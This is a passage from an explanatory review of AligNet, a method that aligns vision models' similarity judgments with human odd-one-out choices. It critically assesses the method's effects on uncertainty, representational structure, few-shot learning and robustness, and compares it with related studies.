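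People's answers depend on context, so even a model that perfectly matched the majority would miss part of how they judge similarity. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignored context picked the dog as the odd one out, leaving the two vehicles. People who saw the three pictures alongside a deer picked the canoe, leaving the two pictures with animals. AligNet can't capture such shifts because it gives every image one fixed position. When Born and colleagues let the similarities vary with the context picture, odd-one-out accuracy rose by up to 15% over a version that ignored context. Both the original models and the AligNet models improved.

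### Uncertainty and response times

The *Nature* paper also reports that aligned models have more humanlike uncertainty. It measures a model's uncertainty about a triplet by the entropy of its three probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} p\log p$$

Entropy is zero when the model gives one answer a probability of 1, and highest when all three answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 1.10. The probabilities for the fox, cat and starfish have an entropy of 0.91, so uncertainty is fairly high even though one answer is clearly the most likely.

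The group used response times to measure people's uncertainty, assuming that harder choices take longer. The median was 2.04 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.07 for fine-grained ones and 3.25 for coarse-grained ones. On coarse-grained triplets, the rank correlation between model entropy and human response time ranged from -0.01 to 0.18 across models before alignment and from 0.48 to 0.51 afterwards. (The preprint's supplement gives the same aligned correlations as close to 0.4.) Correlations also rose at the other two levels, although the original models had already reached 0.21 to 0.43 on class-boundary triplets.

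Response time is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. People may be slow because they are distracted or because a picture is hard to make out. Within each level, response times correlated only weakly to moderately (0.33 to 0.44) with how much the five participants disagreed. The measure of disagreement is also noisy, because each triplet has so few answers.

The result also concerns something narrower than general overconfidence, which the paper's introduction names as a weakness of AI systems. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, but the entropy test involves only similarity choices, most of which have no correct answer. The test also checks only the ranking of triplets from easy to hard, so a model could be far too certain about all of them and still score well. The teacher was fitted to estimates of human uncertainty, so it is not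 very surprising that its students learned some of it.

### How the representations moved

To find out what had changed inside the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of ImageNet images before and after training. They grouped the pairs using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Because training tends to enlarge all the representations, they expressed each change relative to the model's other changes, in standard deviations. These are the average changes for ViT-B, with Lampinen and Greff's examples of each relationship:

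| Relationship | Example | Change in relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same narrow category | Two golden retrievers | -1.73 |
| Same everyday category | Poodle and golden retriever | -1.51 |
| Same broad category | Owl and poodle | -0.75 |
| Different broad categories | Owl and truck | +0.40 |

The closer two images are in the hierarchy, the more their representations moved toward each other. For example, the lizards that ViT-B had placed near plants and fruits ended up near other animals. Living things also moved closer to each other and away from non-living things.

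AligNet training doesn't use the WordNet hierarchy, so the students must have learned this order from the triplets and the teacher's similarities. Part of it comes from the sampling, because every triplet contains two images that the teacher places in the same cluster. The rest, including which clusters belong near each other, comes from the teacher's probabilities.

The changes were larger in ViT-B's later layers, where the training objective applies. The students also became much more alike. Before alignment, the broad structure of the representations differed considerably between models with different training histories. Afterwards, the main directions of variation in all four models the group plotted separated animals and food from manufactured objects such as furniture, clothing and musical instruments.

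## Few-shot learning, robustness and the contribution of the human data

The naive transform had shown that closer agreement with people doesn't guarantee better performance on other tasks, so Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the AligNet students on standard vision tasks. They froze each student, trained a linear classifier on its representations, and compared the score with the original model's.

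### One labelled photograph per class

The group measured one-shot accuracy on ten datasets of subjects such as bird species, flowers, textures, scenes and aerial views of land use. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain they mention was 2.7-fold, for DINOv2 on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

ViT-B and DINOv1 had already trained on the ImageNet photographs that make up the AligNet triplets, yet their one-shot accuracy on ImageNet still improved. This suggests that the students' gains did not come simply from more training on ImageNet. Cutting the number of images or triplets by up to a hundredfold preserved most of the few-shot benefit.

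### Unfamiliar subgroups and misleading photographs

BREEDS is a set of four distribution-shift tests, including Entity-13, the few-shot task on which gLocal had helped CLIP most. In these tests, a classifier might learn the class "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. Every student improved on all four tests, and the weakest students improved most. This is what one would expect if AligNet brings members of the same broad group closer together.

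However, the held-out breeds are new only to the classifier. BREEDS uses ImageNet classes, so the AligNet triplets used to train the students already included unlabeled images of these breeds, such as poodles. The comparison is still fair for ViT-B, whose original training included the same classes. For models with other training data, some of the gain could come from training on these images.

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify and people handle better. All the main students improved on it, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The gains on other variants of ImageNet were smaller:

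| Test set | Contents | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that models tend to misread | +5.6 |
| ImageNet-C | Noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images | +1.8 |
| ImageNet ReaL | Original test images with corrected labels | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Sketches, sculptures and other renditions | +1.4 |
| All variants tested | | +2.6 |

Despite these averages, the SigLIP models got slightly worse on corrupted images and artistic renditions. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, improved on most few-shot and BREEDS tests, but its results on the ImageNet variants barely changed or got worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues think AligNet gives models clearer concepts, which doesn't help much with errors caused by blur or an unusual artistic style. The SigLIP 2 results also suggest that better models gain less from this teacher. The group proposes using the largest SigLIP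 2 as a stronger teacher, but has not tried it.

### Comparison with dedicated robustness methods

The *Nature* paper describes AligNet's robustness improvements as comparable to those of state-of-the-art methods designed for the purpose. The evidence is a table in the supplement, which gives these accuracies for models of the same size:

| Training method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
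|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 11.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial training | 8.8 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| Masked autoencoder | 37.4 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| CLIP | 50.0 | 77.7 | 29.3 |
| Supervised training, then AligNet | 15.2 | 40.2 | 72.3 |
| SigLIP, then AligNet | 37.0 | 81.4 | 74.8 |

The claim of parity is based on a comparison with adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The aligned supervised model scores 15.2 on ImageNet-A and the adversarially trained model scores 8.8, but this is a weak comparison because adversarial training did worse there than ordinary training. On ImageNet-R, the aligned model is about ten points behind the adversarially trained one. CLIP and the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, both score far higher than the aligned model on ImageNet-A.

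The ImageNet-C column is hard to interpret because its scores may not all be comparable. The first four rows come from another group's survey, and the column seems to show AligNet raising the supervised model's accuracy by 38 points, while the same supplement reports an average gain of only 1.8 points on this test. Alignment slightly lowered SigLIP's accuracy on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, so the aligned model's high scores there aren't evidence for AligNet. The results support a modest robustness benefit from adding AligNet to other training methods, but they don't show that it matches the best of those methods.

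### Model size and training from scratch

Larger students gained more, with average 10-shot accuracy rising by 2.4 points for ViT-S (22 million weights), 6.3 for ViT-B (87 million) and 8.3 for ViT-L (305 million). On all four BREEDS tests, the smallest of these models was the best at first and the largest was the worst, and AligNet reversed the order. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that a larger model can learn the new broad structure more easily. But the larger models also had more room to improve on BREEDS, so model size may not fully explain the difference.

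The group also trained a ViT-B from random weights on AligNet alone, for a million steps. On BREEDS and THINGS, it did almost as well as students that had ordinary training first. But on one-shot ImageNet, it reached only about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP-B. The AligNet triplets therefore seem to contain most of what a model needs to sort pictures into broad groups, but much less of what it needs to tell 1,000 classes apart. Fine-tuning a trained model with AligNet also takes several orders of magnitude less computation than retraining from scratch, according to a press text from the Bernstein Network, a neuroscience research network.

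### Human judgments or a strong teacher?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the human judgments, because a student that copies the teacher's similarities could pick up useful knowledge unrelated to the THINGS choices.

Muttenthaler and colleagues made a control version, UnAligNet, to separate the effect of the human data from that of the teacher's original knowledge and the training procedure. The teacher is the same model without the linear transform fitted to human judgments, and the students again train on its similarities for ImageNet triplets. This process uses no human odd-one-out choices, so any improvement must come from the teacher's original knowledge or the training procedure.

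For agreement with people, the human data make a large difference:

| Student and test | Original | UnAligNet | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, THINGS | 34.92% | 47.47% | 60.45% |
| DINOv2, THINGS | 51.24% | 49.49% | 62.13% |
| SigLIP-B, THINGS | 43.20% | 46.44% | 62.54% |
| ViT-B, coarse-grained Levels | 36.10% | 56.15% | 67.72% |
| DINOv2, coarse-grained Levels | 57.38% | 49.37% | 68.56% |
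| SigLIP-B, coarse-grained Levels | 46.88% | 51.72% | 68.47% |

Copying the unadjusted teacher accounted for about half of ViT-B's total improvement on THINGS. It made DINOv2 match human judgments less closely, probably because DINOv2 already matched them better than the unadjusted teacher did.

In few-shot learning, by contrast, one-shot scores after UnAligNet were much closer to those after AligNet than to the original models' scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that the teacher and the distillation method (training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs) account for a large part of the few-shot improvement. AligNet did better than UnAligNet in 80 of 110 comparisons. The overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but most of the points in the group's plot lie only slightly in AligNet's favour.

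The 32 improvements out of 40 therefore reflect the effect of the whole method, and the human judgments account for only a small part of the gain. This is consistent with the modest few-shot gains from gLocal, which used no stronger teacher.

Muttenthaler and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the human data in AligNet plays a larger role on BREEDS. When they fine-tuned the teacher itself on AligNet, its scores rose on all four tests. The teacher was the source of the similarities, so it can't have gained by copying a stronger model. On Entity-30, some students even outperformed it.

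Another possible explanation is that the teacher's additional training on ImageNet triplets built from clusters tightened its broad groups without any human input. Fine-tuning the teacher on UnAligNet and testing it on BREEDS would help settle this, but the group compared AligNet and UnAligNet downstream only on one-shot accuracy.

### What the human judgments changed

The AligNet version of ViT-B drew images from the same narrow category together relative to other pairs, while the UnAligNet version pushed them apart by an average of 1.78 standard deviations. After looking at examples, the group suspected that UnAligNet was separating photographs by superficial features, such as whether they were in colour or black and white.

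They tested this with 49 people recruited online. From pairs of photographs in the same ImageNet category, they chose the 200 on which the two versions disagreed most. In half of these pairs, AligNet placed the photographs much closer together than UnAligNet did, and in the other half the reverse was true. The participants rated how similar the contents of each pair were on a scale from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore superficial visual features.

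All 49 raters gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet treated as more similar. Across the pairs, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and -0.12 (not significantly different from zero) with UnAligNet's.

This is good evidence that the human data changed what the model treats as similar, even within narrow categories that the THINGS triplets rarely cover. The correlations would probably be closer for ordinary pairs, because the group deliberately chose cases where the two versions conflict, so when one matches human judgments, the other will tend not to. The instructions also favoured the version that gives less weight to style. The study measured similarity, not accuracy. Since UnAligNet students did nearly as well at one-shot classification, moving the members of each category closer together can't be the main source of the few-shot gain.

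### Evidence from other models and other human data

The best-known outside evidence comes from Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They compared 491 ImageNet models with similarity ratings collected by Peterson and colleagues, tested the models' few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, and found a U-shaped relationship between alignment and few-shot accuracy.

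Their explanation treats learning as communication over a noisy line. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to A than to B?" Suppose the student's own similarities contradict a fraction ε of the answers. The information that gets through per answer is then

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

and the number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/*C*. With 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with none, and with 30% about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers carry no information. Beyond that, learning gets easier again, because a student that is reliably wrong can reverse every answer.

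The models' results had the predicted shape but match the theory only loosely. In the theory, the worst case is 50% disagreement, but the statistical test measured how far each model was from the average alignment of all 491 models. It's also doubtful that poorly aligned models succeed by systematically reversing human judgments. They may have good representations organised in some other way.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found large differences in robustness. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models averaged 59.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 10.3% for five average ones and 30.9% for the five least aligned. But these models also differed in size, architecture and training. After a correction for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between the U-shaped measure and three robustness tests were only 0.11 to 0.24.

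Distillation is a likely confounder, since Sucholutsky and Griffiths observed that it seems to improve both alignment and few-shot learning. For example, UnAligNet raised ViT-B's agreement with people from near chance to a middling level. The U-shape would predict poor few-shot learning at that level, but one-shot scores after UnAligNet were generally close to those after AligNet.

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, changed the models directly, as AligNet does. Kornblith and Muttenthaler are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check, but the human data were very different. They came from the NIGHTS dataset, for which people saw a reference picture and chose which of two variations looked more like it. All three pictures usually show the same kind of thing and differ in pose, layout, colour or the number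 of objects.

Fine-tuning on these choices reduced object-counting errors in 35 of 36 comparisons and improved depth estimation in 27 of 36. It also helped models find matching clothes in a shop's photographs, but it mostly lowered accuracy on standard classification of natural images. One plausible reason is that two pictures can look very alike and still belong to different categories.

Sundaram and colleagues then trained models on the same number of triplets from other sources. Triplets based on ImageNet's category labels had little effect on counting and clothes retrieval, which suggests that the NIGHTS gains came from the human judgments and not just from extra training. THINGS triplets made performance on these tasks worse. That fits AligNet's finding that direct fine-tuning on THINGS does harm, but it also shows that the type of judgment has to suit the task, since knowing that an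 elephant is more like a dog than an aeroplane is of little use for counting elephants.

AligNet has little effect on low-level similarity. On BAPPS, a dataset of human comparisons between small, distorted image patches, scores changed by less than two points, and most models improved slightly.

Other researchers have used human-aligned models in neuroscience. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that such models make it easier to identify what a person is looking at from their brain signals. Resembling human perception is an advantage in itself for that task, so the result is weak evidence about how well the models classify images.

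### Interpretability, trust and human error

The *Nature* abstract presents AligNet as a step towards "more robust, interpretable and human-aligned" systems. The paper's evidence on interpretability is indirect. Images are grouped more clearly in the students' representations, but this doesn't show whether people can understand a model's individual features.

Three papers from 2026 address the link between human alignment and interpretability more directly. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compares DINOv2 with a version aligned to human similarity judgments and with the newer DINOv3. The aligned version was significantly more interpretable than either, though its features were visually less rich. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, showed people what a feature responds to and asked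 them to predict where it would activate in a new image. Models that agreed more with people on coarse-grained similarity tended to have more interpretable features, while fine-grained agreement did not predict interpretability. This favours the kind of structure that AligNet teaches, but the second paper's result is only a correlation.

Such tests are still needed when a model's task performance improves. *Capability != Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between how interpretable vision models were and how well they performed.

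Google DeepMind (2025) also calls the work a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". The modest robustness gains are relevant to trust, but the experiments didn't test whether people rely on aligned models more appropriately or whether the models fail less often in real use.

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for context or more complex relations between images. They also note that the teacher learns a single similarity structure for everyone, although people may differ systematically, for example between cultures. Sucholutsky and Griffiths similarly caution that their ratings, averaged over a large group, may not represent any of its members.

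The third limitation is that human judgment contains errors and contradictions, so perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that aligned models could reproduce or amplify social biases in the human data. They also note that human ideas of similarity may not help with problems such as protein folding and drug design, where a model needs to capture the underlying physical laws.
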